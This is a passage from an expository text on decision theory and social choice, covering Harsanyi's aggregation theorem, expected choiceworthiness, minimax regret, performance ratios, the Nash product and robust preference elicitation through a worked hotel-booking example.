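Harsanyi's premises can become inconsistent if people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of a dry summer is 90% and Bob thinks it is 10%. One ticket gives Ann a prize if the summer is dry, and another gives her the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. Ann prefers the first ticket and Bob is indifferent, so by unanimity the overall ranking must place the first ticket higher. If that ranking follows expected utility, it must assign a dry summer a probability above 50%. If the prize goes to Bob instead, he prefers the coin ticket and Ann is indifferent, so the same ranking must assign a dry summer a probability below 50%.

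No single probability satisfies both conditions. Danan and colleagues trace this result through a series of papers beginning with Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser's in 1979. They add that the conflict can arise even when people have the same beliefs, if some of them dislike not knowing the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) also cautions that Harsanyi's theorem fails for preferences that use subjective probabilities.

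One response is to respect people's tastes without deferring to their beliefs. Greaves attributes to Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont the argument that individuals are sovereign about what they like but not about the facts. Fleurbaey and Zuber tentatively suggest settling on probabilities first, then aggregating preferences. For example, a council could ask a meteorologist about the summer weather and residents about the pool. Unanimity would then apply only to the preferences residents would have if they accepted the meteorologist's forecast, which may differ from their actual preferences. The travel agent avoids this conflict if the types differ only in taste, because the agent can use one set of probabilities for all of them.

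### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had a second argument for adding up utilities. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The observer satisfies the vNM conditions for lotteries over both who they will be and what will happen. Under what Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, an observer who is certain to become Ann ranks lotteries exactly as Ann does.

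Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, write the result as

V(z, ℓ) = z₁U₁(ℓ) + z₂U₂(ℓ) + … + zₙUₙ(ℓ),

where zᵢ is the chance of becoming person i and Uᵢ(ℓ) is that person's expected utility from the lottery ℓ. Expected utility gives the average over identities, and acceptance makes each Uᵢ a vNM utility for person i.

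The weights are now equal by assumption, but the observer has to supply the common scale by deciding, for example, whether it is better to be the first resident with A or the third with C. Two observers who answer differently can both satisfy Harsanyi's premises and rank A and C differently. For the travel agent, zᵢ is the probability that the client is type i. The observer's utilities then put combinations such as "option x, for a client of type t" on a single scale, which we needed earlier to treat types as states.

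Critics such as the economist John Roemer object that the argument replaces justice with self-interested prudence. One can also doubt that the observer should treat the imaginary risk of being Bob like the real risk of a bad outcome. In earlier work, Grant and colleagues applied independence only to mixtures that change the observer's chances of becoming each person but leave the outcome lottery the same. This gives a more general formula that replaces Uᵢ(ℓ) with φᵢ(Uᵢ(ℓ)), where φᵢ is increasing but need not be linear. If φᵢ is the square root for both Ann and Bob, "Ann for certain" scores 0.5 and the toss about 0.71, so the toss is better, as Diamond judged.

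Their 2011 paper characterises observers who use Fleurbaey's criterion instead. If there are at least three people and their preferences meet some mild conditions on variety, only a utilitarian observer fits both formulas.

### Expected choiceworthiness

People can also be unsure which moral theory is right, like Sophie, whose theories were utility types weighted by her confidence in each. Philosophers call an option's value according to a theory its choiceworthiness, and the principle of maximising expected choiceworthiness selects the option with the highest value of

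p₁CW₁(x) + p₂CW₂(x) + … + pₙCWₙ(x),

where pₜ is the probability that theory t is correct and CWₜ(x) is the choiceworthiness of x according to it.

Suppose the three columns of our table are moral theories, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A scores 6.1 and C scores 5.3, so the principle selects A. Someone who followed the most probable theory would choose C, even though the other two theories, with a combined probability of 0.6, both favour A.

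Harsanyi's aggregation theorem only partly supports this principle. If the overall ranking satisfies expected utility and respects unanimity among the theories, it must be represented by a weighted sum of their utilities, but the weights need not be the theories' probabilities. The observer's argument shows that someone must weight each theory by its probability if they have a single vNM ranking of combinations such as "option x, if theory t is right" and would follow any theory they were certain of.

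That ranking requires comparing the stakes of different theories, and a theory with very high stakes may have a large influence even if its probability is small. If we multiply the third theory's values by a thousand, C beats A whenever that theory's probability exceeds about one in a thousand. Normalising the theories prevents this, but it also removes any real differences in how much they imply is at stake.

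## Minimax regret, performance ratios and the Nash product

A weighted sum needs weights, and the travel agent may have no evidence about how common each type of client is. Maximin needs no weights, but it can let a client who dislikes every hotel decide the choice, as happened when we added a fourth type with utilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. One way to avoid both problems is to compare each utility with the best available under that type before looking for the worst case. Minimax regret subtracts the utility from that best, and the performance ratio divides the utility by it. The Nash product instead multiplies the types' gains over a baseline.

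### Minimax regret

An option's regret under a given type is the utility of that type's best available option minus the utility of the option itself. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the four-option table, the types' highest utilities are 10, 9 and 5.

| Option | Regret, type 1 | Regret, type 2 | Regret, type 3 | Largest |
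|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The agent books D. It is nobody's favourite, but whatever the client's type, no other hotel would have been more than 3 points better. The agent could therefore gain at most 3 points by learning the client's type, so regret can also help the agent decide whether to ask another question.

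The fourth type, who dislikes every hotel, no longer has any influence, because its regrets are only 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. More generally, adding a constant to one type's utilities raises its best utility by the same amount, so every regret stays the same. Multiplying type 3's utilities by ten does matter, because the largest regrets become 40, 10, 6 and 20, and the agent books C. Minimax regret therefore requires comparable units but not comparable levels. D'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem that comparable units lead to ranking options by total utility does not apply to minimax regret, because the theorem assumes that the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities of those two.

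If the agent can randomise, booking A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4 gives expected regrets of 2.4, 0.8 and 2.4. Maximin gave A a probability of only 0.1. No lottery has a lower maximum regret, for the same reason as under maximin. With the least favourable weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, the average regret is 2.4 for A, C and D and 3 for B, so every lottery averages at least 2.4. The weights are the same as before because, for any fixed weights, the option with the lowest average regret also has the highest average utility.

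Manski describes a planner who can divide a population instead of tossing a coin. Suppose patients' average health could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 under surveillance and from 0.4 to 0.9 under aggressive treatment. Maximin assigns everyone to surveillance, even when the planner can divide the patients, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The largest regret is 0.4 for surveillance (0.9 − 0.5) and 0.3 for aggressive treatment (0.7 − 0.4), so minimax regret selects aggressive treatment if everyone must be treated the same way. If the planner can divide the patients, minimax regret assigns 4/7 of them to aggressive treatment, which lowers the largest regret to about 0.17. Manski argues for dividing them because either treatment could be the wrong choice, and a split limits the loss in both cases.

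### The axioms behind minimax regret

Milnor characterised minimax regret with axioms close to those he used for maximin. He kept strong dominance, symmetry, deletion of repeated types, continuity and convexity, weakened the remaining axiom, ordering, and added column linearity (adding a constant to every entry in one column doesn't change the ranking). The weaker ordering axiom still requires a complete ranking for each menu (the list of available options). But adding an option may change how two others compare if the new option is better than all the old ones under at least one type.

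These axioms lead to minimax regret because, by column linearity, subtracting the highest entry in each column from the whole column doesn't change the ranking. The table then contains the regrets with minus signs, and the best entry in each column is 0. The weaker ordering axiom guarantees that adding a row without positive entries to such a table doesn't change the ranking of the other rows. Among tables of this form, the criterion therefore satisfies all of maximin's axioms, so it must select the row with the highest minimum, which is the row with the smallest maximum regret.

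No criterion that satisfies symmetry and strong dominance can also satisfy column linearity, full independence of the menu and deletion of repeated types. Equal weighting is the only such criterion that satisfies both column linearity and full independence of the menu, but it counts repeated types separately. Of the three conditions, maximin violates only column linearity, and minimax regret violates only independence of the menu. Someone who rejects minimax regret because it depends on the menu therefore has to give up either column linearity or deletion of repeated types.

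*Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity* (Stoye 2011) gives axioms for minimax regret when options can be lotteries, and also for maximin, Hurwicz's rule and the Pareto ranking. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung 2018) restates Stoye's list for minimax regret. Maximin also satisfies much of this list, including a complete and transitive ranking within each menu, a form of dominance, continuity, and the convexity axiom, which Stoye calls ambiguity aversion. Stoye's symmetry axiom allows swapping the labels of two types, and also swapping two groups of different sizes if every option has a constant utility within each group. It therefore takes the place of a separate axiom for deleting repeated types.

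Minimax regret satisfies a version of independence that maximin violates. If we mix every option on the menu with the same lottery in the same proportion, its ranking doesn't change. Earlier, mixing A and C each with a 90% chance of C reversed maximin's ranking of the two. Doing the same to all four hotels shrinks every regret to a tenth. A's largest regret falls from 4 to 0.4 and C's from 6 to 0.6, so A still ranks higher.

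Stoye replaces full menu independence with the condition that adding or removing an option that is never strictly best under any type does not affect how the others compare. A fifth hotel worth (9, 8, 4) would have a largest regret of 1, so the agent would book it. But it would not be strictly best under any type, so the regrets of the other four would stay the same.

### How an unchosen option changes the choice

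Adding a hotel E worth (2, 2, 10), perhaps a silent retreat that only type 3 would enjoy, raises type 3's best utility from 5 to 10. The largest regrets are now 9 for A, 6 for B, 6 for C, 7 for D and 8 for E. The agent does not book E, but adding it changes the choice from D to C, which ties with B even though C dominates B. The choice changes because D is now 7 points short of type 3's favourite, up from 2.

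If the agent can randomise, the best lottery is about 47% A and 53% E, with a largest regret of 4.2. Adding E therefore removes C from the lottery.

This looks odd because E does not change how C and D compare. D is still 3 points better for type 1, and C is still better by 1 point for type 2 and 2 points for type 3. One could say that type 3's large regret is a reason to book E, but not to book C.

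Comparing hotels two at a time can also lead to a cycle. Take three hotels x, y and z worth (6, 5, 1), (3, 7, 2) and (4, 4, 4). If only x and y are available, the largest regret is 2 for x and 3 for y, so minimax regret selects x. It likewise selects y over z and z over x. An agent who compared the hotels in pairs might pay a small fee to swap x for z, another to swap z for y and a third to return to x. With all three available, each has a largest regret of 3, so the agent has no reason to swap.

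Dominated options never have this effect because they are never strictly best under any type. Deleting B from the four-option table leaves the other regrets unchanged, although deleting it did change the choice when we scaled each type's utilities from worst to best.

People's choices do depend on dominated options. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 106 people could have $6 or a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose an ugly pen, and 46% of them took the nice pen and only 2% the ugly one. Minimax regret cannot explain this, so Gulko and Leung propose a rule called maximin safety, which compares each option with the worst one instead of the best. Under each type, it subtracts the worst available utility from the option's utility, and it selects the option whose smallest margin is highest. In our table, D's margins are 3, 2 and 2, while every other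 hotel is the worst for some type and so has a smallest margin of 0. D therefore wins. But without B, D would be type 2's worst hotel, and A, C and D would all tie at 0. The axioms for this rule are Stoye's, except that the options one can ignore are now those that are never strictly worst. Gulko and Leung consider the two rules about equally reasonable, so Stoye's other axioms alone do not favour comparing with the best option over comparing with the worst.

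### Whether a robust choice should depend on the menu

Some authors accept menu dependence as a consequence of not having probabilities. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye 2011) even uses it to define ambiguity. On this approach, an agent who reverses their preference between C and D when E is added to the menu reveals uncertainty that they have not reduced to probabilities.

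Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational choice has to depend on the menu. In his version of Pascal's wager, a secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. Following a particular faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if a rival god does, and −1 if none does. The chooser, Blaise, is completely ignorant about which is true. With only one faith available, he might well follow it. With more than twenty, he has no reason to prefer one to another, and picking one at random is worse than a secular life whether or not a god exists. If some god exists, a random pick among m faiths is worth 9/m − 11(m − 1)/m = −11 + 20/m, which is below −10 when m is above 20. Nehring concludes that Blaise should then live a secular life, but warns that this doesn't carry over to a country that has banned all faiths but one. Minimax regret also recommends the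 faith when there is only one and a secular life when there are several. With one faith, the largest regret is 19 for a secular life and 1 for the faith. With several, it is still 19 for a secular life but 20 for each faith.

Nehring also gives a direct proof, which works for hotels too. Suppose a plain hotel is worth 5 to each of three types, and three themed hotels are worth (8, 3, 3), (3, 8, 3) and (3, 3, 8). By symmetry, an agent who accepts one themed hotel must accept all three. Nehring assumes that the agent must then accept a random pick among them. But the random pick is worth only 4.67 to each type, so the agent should book the plain hotel.

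On a second menu, the agent has the plain hotel (5, 5, 5), the first themed hotel (8, 3, 3) and a more extreme version worth (10, 0, 0). Nehring's independence axiom implies column linearity, so we can subtract 3 from the first column and add 2 to the other two, which gives (2, 7, 7), (5, 5, 5) and (7, 2, 2). Types 2 and 3 have the same utilities, so we can merge them and get (2, 7), (5, 5) and (7, 2). By symmetry, the first and last options are equally acceptable, but a coin toss between them is worth only 4.5 under each type, so the agent should choose the middle option, which is the themed hotel. The agent therefore books the plain hotel from the first menu and the themed hotel from the second, although both were available each time.

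Nehring thinks the conflict is harmless. The agent has already used all its judgements about which hotel is better to rule out dominated options, and is now looking for the choice with the most even support from the different points of view. That choice can depend on which other hotels are available, whereas a judgement that the plain hotel is better than the themed one could not.

This is a good reply to someone who finds menu dependence incoherent, but the menu is still just as arbitrary. The agent has to decide whether it includes a fully booked hotel, or one in the next town. A tour operator who prefers to sell C could also list E without expecting anyone to book it. The argument is easier to accept for the wager than for E, because the extra faiths are rivals to the one Blaise is considering, while E doesn't change how C compares with D.

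Nehring's own rule rescales the values under each type so that the lowest and highest among the undominated options become 0 and 1, then applies a form of leximin. If the agent can randomise over our four hotels, the rule selects a coin toss between A and C. It also selects a coin toss between any two options that unanimity does not rank, even if one is better by 100 points under one type and worse by 1 under another. Nehring defends this result but expects the rule to prove too simple.

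### The performance ratio

The performance ratio of an option under a type is its utility divided by the best utility available under that type. A cautious chooser selects the option whose lowest ratio across types is highest. Computer scientists use a similar measure, the competitive ratio, to compare an algorithm that must act before receiving all its input with one that has the full input from the start.

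| Option | Ratio, type 1 | Ratio, type 2 | Ratio, type 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

D wins again, with at least 60% of the best available utility under every type. A lottery with a 3/7 chance of A and a 4/7 chance of C would raise this minimum to about 66%.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that their axioms for maximin also characterise minimax regret and the competitive ratio. With two actions, closure under union, the condition from the chocolate example, is enough. With more actions, they add a second, more technical axiom. The three criteria choose differently from our table, but they can share axioms because Brafman and Tennenholtz don't take the utilities as given. They start from a pattern of choices and ask whether some table of values would produce it. If minimax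 regret produces a pattern from one table, maximin produces the same pattern from the table of negated regrets. The competitive ratio is likewise maximin applied to a table of ratios. The theorem also includes the less obvious converse, that minimax regret and the competitive ratio can each produce any pattern that maximin can, given a suitable table.

Their axioms also vary only what the chooser considers possible and keep the list of actions fixed, so they don't address menu dependence. But if we add E to our table, the lowest ratios become 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B and C, 0.3 for D and 0.2 for E. The choice moves from D to a tie between B and C, as it did under minimax regret.

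### A guarantee for every set of weights

Suppose the council accepts that it should maximise a weighted sum of the residents' utilities but cannot agree on any weights. Weber's *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, in the journal *Management Science*, proposes comparing each option's weighted sum with the highest weighted sum available under the same weights. The performance index of an option x is the lowest such ratio over all possible weights:

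ρ(x) = min over weights w of [Σ wₜuₜ(x) ÷ max over options y of Σ wₜuₜ(y)].

Utilities must not be negative, and some option must have a positive utility under every type. There are infinitely many weights, but Weber's boundary result lets us check only those that put everything on a single type. The index is therefore the lowest performance ratio, which is 0.6 for D.

D has at least 60% of the best utility under each type, so its weighted sum is at least 60% of the same weighted sum of the three best utilities. No option can exceed that sum of best utilities, so D achieves at least 60% of the best option's weighted sum. With equal weights, for example, D averages 5.33 and the best option, A, averages 6.67, so D achieves 80%. It falls to 60% only when all the weight is on type 3.

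The council can use the same method if it knows something about the weights. Suppose, as before, that its members put the third resident's weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and split the rest equally. The council then only needs to check the two ends of the range. A has the highest weighted sum at 0.4 (6.1), and C has the highest at 0.6 (5.2). The lowest ratios are about 0.85 for A, 0.66 for B, 0.87 for C and 0.84 for D, so the council builds C. Narrowing the range of weights can never lower an option's guarantee, and here it raises C's from 0.4 to 0.87.

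One of Weber's examples applies the index to a disagreement about the criterion. Suppose some council members care about the lowest utility and others about the average. The highest achievable value is 4 for the lowest utility and 6.67 for the average. C achieves 100% of the first and 80% of the second, so it achieves at least 80% of the best possible score whatever weights the members give the two criteria. D guarantees only 75% of the best possible score.

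Like maximin, the performance index can permit a dominated option. If D were unavailable, B and C would tie at 0.4. Weber solves this with an augmented index, which mixes in a little of the average ratio:

(1 − ε) × lowest ratio + ε × average ratio.

For any ε above 0, the option with the highest augmented index is efficient. With ε = 0.1 and D unavailable, B scores about 0.415 and C about 0.433. If ε is too large, the average outweighs the guarantee. With all four options available, the augmented index selects D up to ε of about 0.74, then C up to about 0.96, and then A. To limit the loss in the guarantee to δ, we keep ε at or below δ divided by the highest average ratio that any option achieves. Here that ratio is A's 0.733, so any ε up to about 0.068 keeps the loss to at most 0.05. With n types, the method takes n + 1 optimisations, one to find each type's best utility and one to maximise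 the augmented index.

Weber also calculates weights from the selected option, setting them so that every type contributes equally to that option's weighted sum. For D these are about 0.22, 0.26 and 0.52. They describe the trade-off between types at D, but we cannot use them to find D, because C has a higher weighted sum under the same weights.

He prefers ratios to regret because regret depends on the units. Multiplying type 3's utilities by ten changed the minimax regret choice to C but leaves every ratio unchanged. Ratios also distinguish between losing 3 points out of 1,000 and losing 3 out of 4. But unlike regret, ratios depend on where the zeros are set. If we add 10 to type 3's utilities, its ratios become 0.73, 0.93, 1 and 0.87, and A is chosen, with a lowest ratio of 0.73. Weber treats shifting a criterion to make it non-negative as harmless because it does not change which option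 is best under any given weights. But it can change which option has the best guarantee, so the user still has to justify the zeros.

### The Nash product

Multiplying the utilities is another compromise between the average and the minimum. Weber describes a family of averages computed by raising each utility to a power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p decreases without limit it approaches the lowest utility. Between these cases, at p = 0, the geometric mean replaces the formula. For three equally weighted types, it is the cube root of the product of their utilities.

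The Nash product multiplies each type's gain over a baseline d, which is the outcome if no option is chosen:

N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ).

With a baseline of zero for every type, the Nash product is 90 for A, 64 for B, 140 for C and 126 for D, so C is chosen. A has the highest total, but its product is lower than C's because its third factor is only 1.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash considered two people who can agree on any available lottery and get a known baseline if they do not agree. He showed that maximising the product is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

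- The agreement is efficient.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they get equal gains.
- Giving one person's utilities a new zero or unit changes nothing, provided the baseline changes with them.
- Removing options that the rule did not select changes nothing.

The proof begins by choosing units in which the agreement with the highest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair with (1, 1) would raise the product. If every pair of non-negative gains adding up to at most 2 were available, the first two axioms would require choosing (1, 1). The fourth axiom then requires the same choice when the unavailable pairs are removed.

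The product also works with three types. If the agent can randomise and the baseline is zero, a lottery with a 41% chance of A and a 59% chance of C gives the highest product, about 170.

Nash's theorem selects one agreement. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura show that a society must rank all its lotteries by the product of people's gains if the ranking satisfies Pareto dominance, symmetry, continuity and a form of menu independence. They measure gains from an origin, an outcome among the worst imaginable for everyone. Menu independence here means that the ranking of two lotteries depends only on everyone's vNM utilities for those two and for the origin.

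The main step starts with two options that give types 1 and 2 gains of (k, 1) and (1, k), with the other types indifferent between them. By symmetry, the two options rank equally. Since each type's unit is arbitrary, (ka, b) and (a, kb) must also rank equally for any positive a and b, so multiplying type 1's gain by k is as good as multiplying type 2's gain by k. Setting b = 1 and k = y shows that gains of (a, y) are as good as gains of (ay, 1), so only the product of the two gains can matter. Arrow's theorem rules out such a ranking when there is nothing to compare the two options with, but here the baseline serves as a fixed third option.

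### Why the baseline decides the choice

If we multiply type 3's utilities and baseline by ten, every product becomes ten times as large and the agent still books C. Adding the same constant to a type's utilities and baseline doesn't change the choice either. The product therefore requires no comparison of units between types, unlike minimax regret. But it requires a baseline, and any of the three efficient hotels can be chosen, depending on the baseline.

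| Baseline | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 90 | 64 | 140 | 126 | C |
| (3, 3, 0) | 42 | 4 | 20 | 36 | A |
| (4, 4, 1), each type's worst hotel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | D |

With the second baseline, C gives type 1 a gain of 1, while A gives it 7. Raising type 1's baseline therefore makes the product favour options that give type 1 more. This is reasonable in a negotiation, because someone with a good alternative can walk away. It is harder to defend for a council, where it may favour a resident who has a private garden over one who has nowhere to sit. The client's possible types are not negotiating, although "no holiday" would at least be a natural baseline for them.

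Kaneko and Nakamura's proposed origin has the same weakness as scaling by the worst imaginable outcome. If the worst imaginable holiday has utility −95 for type 3 and 0 for the other types, type 3's gains are 96, 99, 100 and 98. These differ little in percentage terms, so type 3 has almost no influence and A wins easily.

The product also stops making sense when an option leaves types below their baseline. With a baseline of (5, 5, 0), types 1 and 2 would both rather have no holiday than stay at B. Their gains are −1 and −1, but these multiply to a positive number, so B scores 4. One therefore has to rule out any option that leaves a type below its baseline, and no options may remain.

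With a fixed baseline, a hotel's product does not depend on which other hotels are on the menu. With a baseline of zero, adding E, whose product is 40, leaves C on top. Using each type's worst available hotel as the baseline makes the product depend on the menu. With either kind of baseline, listing a type more than once can change the ranking. With a baseline of zero, listing type 1 twice gives A 900, D 882, C 560 and B 256, so A wins instead of C.

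### Properties compared

In the table below, "menu" means that adding or removing an option never changes how two others compare. "Units" means that multiplying one type's utilities (and its baseline, if any) by a positive number changes nothing. The Nash product uses a fixed baseline that every option exceeds under every type.

| Criterion | Choice from the four options | Pareto dominance | Menu | Units | Repeated types do not matter |
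|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity ranking | A, C or D | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximin | B or C | no | yes | no | yes |
| Leximin | C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Equal weights | A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Equal weights, scaled from 0 to 1 | A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Leximin, scaled from 0 to 1 | D | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minimax regret | D | no | no | no | yes |
| Performance ratio | D | no | no | yes | yes |
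| Nash product, baseline zero | C | yes | yes | yes | no |

The unanimity ranking satisfies all four conditions only because it leaves so many pairs of options unranked. By Gustafsson's theorem, no complete ranking that treats the types symmetrically can satisfy the first, second and fourth conditions together.

Discarding dominated options after applying minimax regret or the performance ratio changes their first "no" in the table to a "yes". It changes no "yes" to a "no", since neither criterion was independent of the menu to begin with. Maximin, however, loses its independence of the menu when dominated options are discarded. It then permits both (4, 4, 8) and (8, 8, 4) when these are the only options, but if (4, 8, 8) is added, it rules out (4, 4, 8), which is now dominated, and still permits (8, 8, 4).

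## Narrowing the set of possible utility functions

Adding one type to the travel agent's list changed which hotel maximin selected, so the selection depends on the list as well as the criterion. The agent can build the list from general conditions that most people's utility functions satisfy, the client's past choices, and the client's answers to direct questions.

### General conditions and stochastic dominance

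For money, the weakest general condition is that more is better. Suppose one lottery pays 0, 50 or 100 (in thousands of pounds) with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and another pays the same amounts with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The expected utility of either one is

EU = u(0) + [u(50) − u(0)] × P(at least 50) + [u(100) − u(50)] × P(100).

If more is better, neither bracket is negative. The first lottery has an 80% chance of paying at least 50, against 70% for the second, and a 50% chance of paying 100, against 40%. The first lottery's expected utility is therefore at least as high under every such function. Economists say that one lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more. If it were less likely to do so for some amount, a function that rises almost entirely at that amount would rank the other lottery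 higher. So first-order stochastic dominance is the unanimity ranking over all utility functions for which more is better.

Jansen and colleagues also define dominance for outcomes other than money, even when the chooser can rank only some of them. One option dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function consistent with the known part of the ranking. For example, if the agent knows only that the client prefers a sea view to a courtyard, a 70% chance of the sea view dominates a 60% chance, where the client gets the courtyard otherwise.

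Risk aversion is a stronger condition. A risk-averse person never prefers a lottery to receiving its average payoff for certain. Their utility function is therefore concave, meaning that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. One option has second-order stochastic dominance over another if every increasing concave utility function ranks it at least as high. By this criterion, a sure 45 ranks above an even chance of 0 or 80, because the lottery's average is 40. First-order dominance does not rank these two, since only the lottery can pay 80.

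To test for second-order dominance, we compare average shortfalls below every target. With a target of 60, a sure 45 falls short by 15, while the lottery falls short by 60 half the time, or 30 on average. This test is enough because, over finitely many amounts, every increasing concave function is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions that rise at a constant rate up to some target and are flat after it. The two sets of functions generate the same cone, so they have the same unanimity ranking.

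Both rankings leave many pairs of lotteries unranked, and a worst-case criterion can give strange results over such large sets of utility functions. Suppose we scale every concave function to run from 0 at no money to 1 at £100. None of them lies below the straight line between those points, so every lottery has its lowest expected utility under the straight line. Maximin then selects the lottery with the highest average payoff, however risky it is. If we instead rank lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent, only the lowest payoff matters. A 90% chance of £100 is then worth almost nothing, because some functions reach 0.9 within the first few pounds.

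### The worst case after a few answers

Stated choices can greatly shrink these sets. On the scale above, someone who prefers a sure 50 to a 60% chance of 100 gives 50 a utility of at least 0.6. This is similar to the question about the ticket for Cardiff or Amsterdam, but the person doesn't have to find the exact chance at which they are indifferent. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the prizes' utilities, so every choice between two lotteries gives a linear inequality like this one. Judgements about strength of preference also give linear inequalities. If going from b to a is at least as good as going from d to c, then u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

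In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) combine such inequalities with general conditions, such as risk aversion or S-shaped utility (averse to risk among gains but drawn to it among losses). They then look for the decision with the best worst case over all the utility functions that satisfy both. Researchers call this approach preference-robust optimisation. Armbruster and Delage apply it to dividing money between assets, and a much smaller problem of that kind shows the steps.

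Suppose a risk-averse investor has 50. A fund doubles whatever they put in with probability 3/4 and loses all of it with probability 1/4. We scale utility so that u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and score each portfolio by its lowest possible gain in expected utility over keeping the money. Before the investor answers any questions about their preferences, u(50) could be almost 1, so any investment might make them worse off, and keeping all the money scores highest.

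Now the investor tells us they would take a 70% chance of 100 over a sure 50, so u(50) ≤ 0.7. Putting everything into the fund has an expected utility of 0.75, a gain of at least 0.05 over u(50). Investing half guarantees a gain of only 0.025, so investing everything is the best choice under the criterion.

The investor then adds that they would take a sure 75 over a 90% chance of 100, so u(75) ≥ 0.9. Investing half leaves them with 75 or 25, and the gain is

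0.75u(75) + 0.25u(25) − u(50).

Risk aversion implies that u(25) is at least half of u(50). The gain from investing half is therefore at least 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.0625. This is more than the 0.05 from investing everything, and no other share guarantees as much, so the recommendation is now to invest half.

The set still contains infinitely many functions, but we can find the worst one by solving a linear programme. Once we fix the utilities of the amounts mentioned in the answers, the lowest concave function through those points consists of straight lines between them. We therefore only have to choose those few utilities, subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve such problems quickly, even with thousands of unknowns.

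We also have to choose the portfolio, which makes the whole problem a maximum of a minimum. Every linear minimisation has a dual, a linear maximisation with the same value, whose unknowns are multipliers for the inequalities. In the example, the multipliers that gave the guarantee of 0.0625 were 0.75 for the second answer, 0.25 for the condition on u(25) and 0.875 for the first answer. If we replace the minimisation with its dual, both steps are maximisations, so we can find the portfolio and the multipliers together in a single programme. With finitely many scenarios and payoffs that are linear in the amounts invested, that programme is linear too.

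Armbruster and Delage give two other versions, one of which maximises the lowest certainty equivalent. The other maximises a separate objective, but only among decisions that are at least as good as a benchmark under every remaining function. If the investor wanted the highest average payoff among portfolios that are never worse than keeping the money, they would put everything into the fund, because its gain is still at least 0.05.

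### Several decisions for the same client

*Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) extends the approach to a series of decisions. This is difficult because finding the worst case separately for each decision can assume a different utility function each time.

Suppose the travel agent will book ten holidays for the same client, whose type never changes, and the utilities add up. Booking A once and C nine times gives the three types totals of 46, 72 and 46, so it guarantees at least 46, while booking C every time guarantees only 40. But an agent who works out the worst case for each booking separately treats the client as type 3 on one holiday and type 1 on another. This agent counts 1 for A and 4 for each C, which values the mixed plan at only 37, and so books C ten times.

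The order of the bookings can also matter. If the agent leaves A until last and then considers only the last holiday, maximin ranks C above A and the agent abandons the plan. The agent avoids this by also counting the first nine holidays, which have given type 1 a total of 36 and type 3 a total of 45. Booking A then raises the lowest total to 46, while booking C raises it only to 40.

Taking a separate worst case at each stage makes more sense when tastes actually change. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes a model in which the utility function at each stage depends on what has happened so far.

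### What a question is worth

Suppose that before booking, the agent can ask whether the client is one particular type and get a truthful yes or no. The table below gives the guarantee and the largest regret after the less favourable answer, assuming that the agent books the best hotel by that criterion and does not randomise. The last column gives the average utility if the three types are equally likely and the agent maximises that average.

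| Question | Guaranteed utility | Largest regret | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 6.67 |
| Is the client type 1? | 5 | 2 | 7.33 |
| Is the client type 2? | 4 | 3 | 6.67 |
| Is the client type 3? | 5 | 0 | 8 |

The best question is whether the client is type 3. If so, the agent books C, which is worth 5. If not, the agent books A, which types 1 and 2 both like best. The guarantee rises from 4 to 5 and the largest regret falls from 3 to 0, although the agent may still not know whether the client is type 1 or type 2. Asking whether the client is type 2 has no value by any of the three measures.

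In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) choose questions by the first of these measures. They look for the questions that lead to the highest guaranteed utility, assuming the least favourable answers and then the best recommendation given those answers. In our table, the question about type 1 and the better one about type 3 score the same on this measure.

The first measure has a more serious problem if we again add the fourth type, who values the hotels at only 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The guarantee is now 0.4, and no question can raise it because the client may turn out to be type 4, so an agent using this measure has no reason to ask anything. An agent using regret would still ask about type 3, because that question cuts the largest regret from 3 to 0.1.

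### Choosing the next question and when to stop

In *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) apply minimax regret to real products with many features. Their program finds the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, asks a question, uses the answer to narrow the set of possible utility functions, and repeats until the largest regret falls below a chosen threshold. One could also stop when the burden of another question would outweigh the most it could gain.

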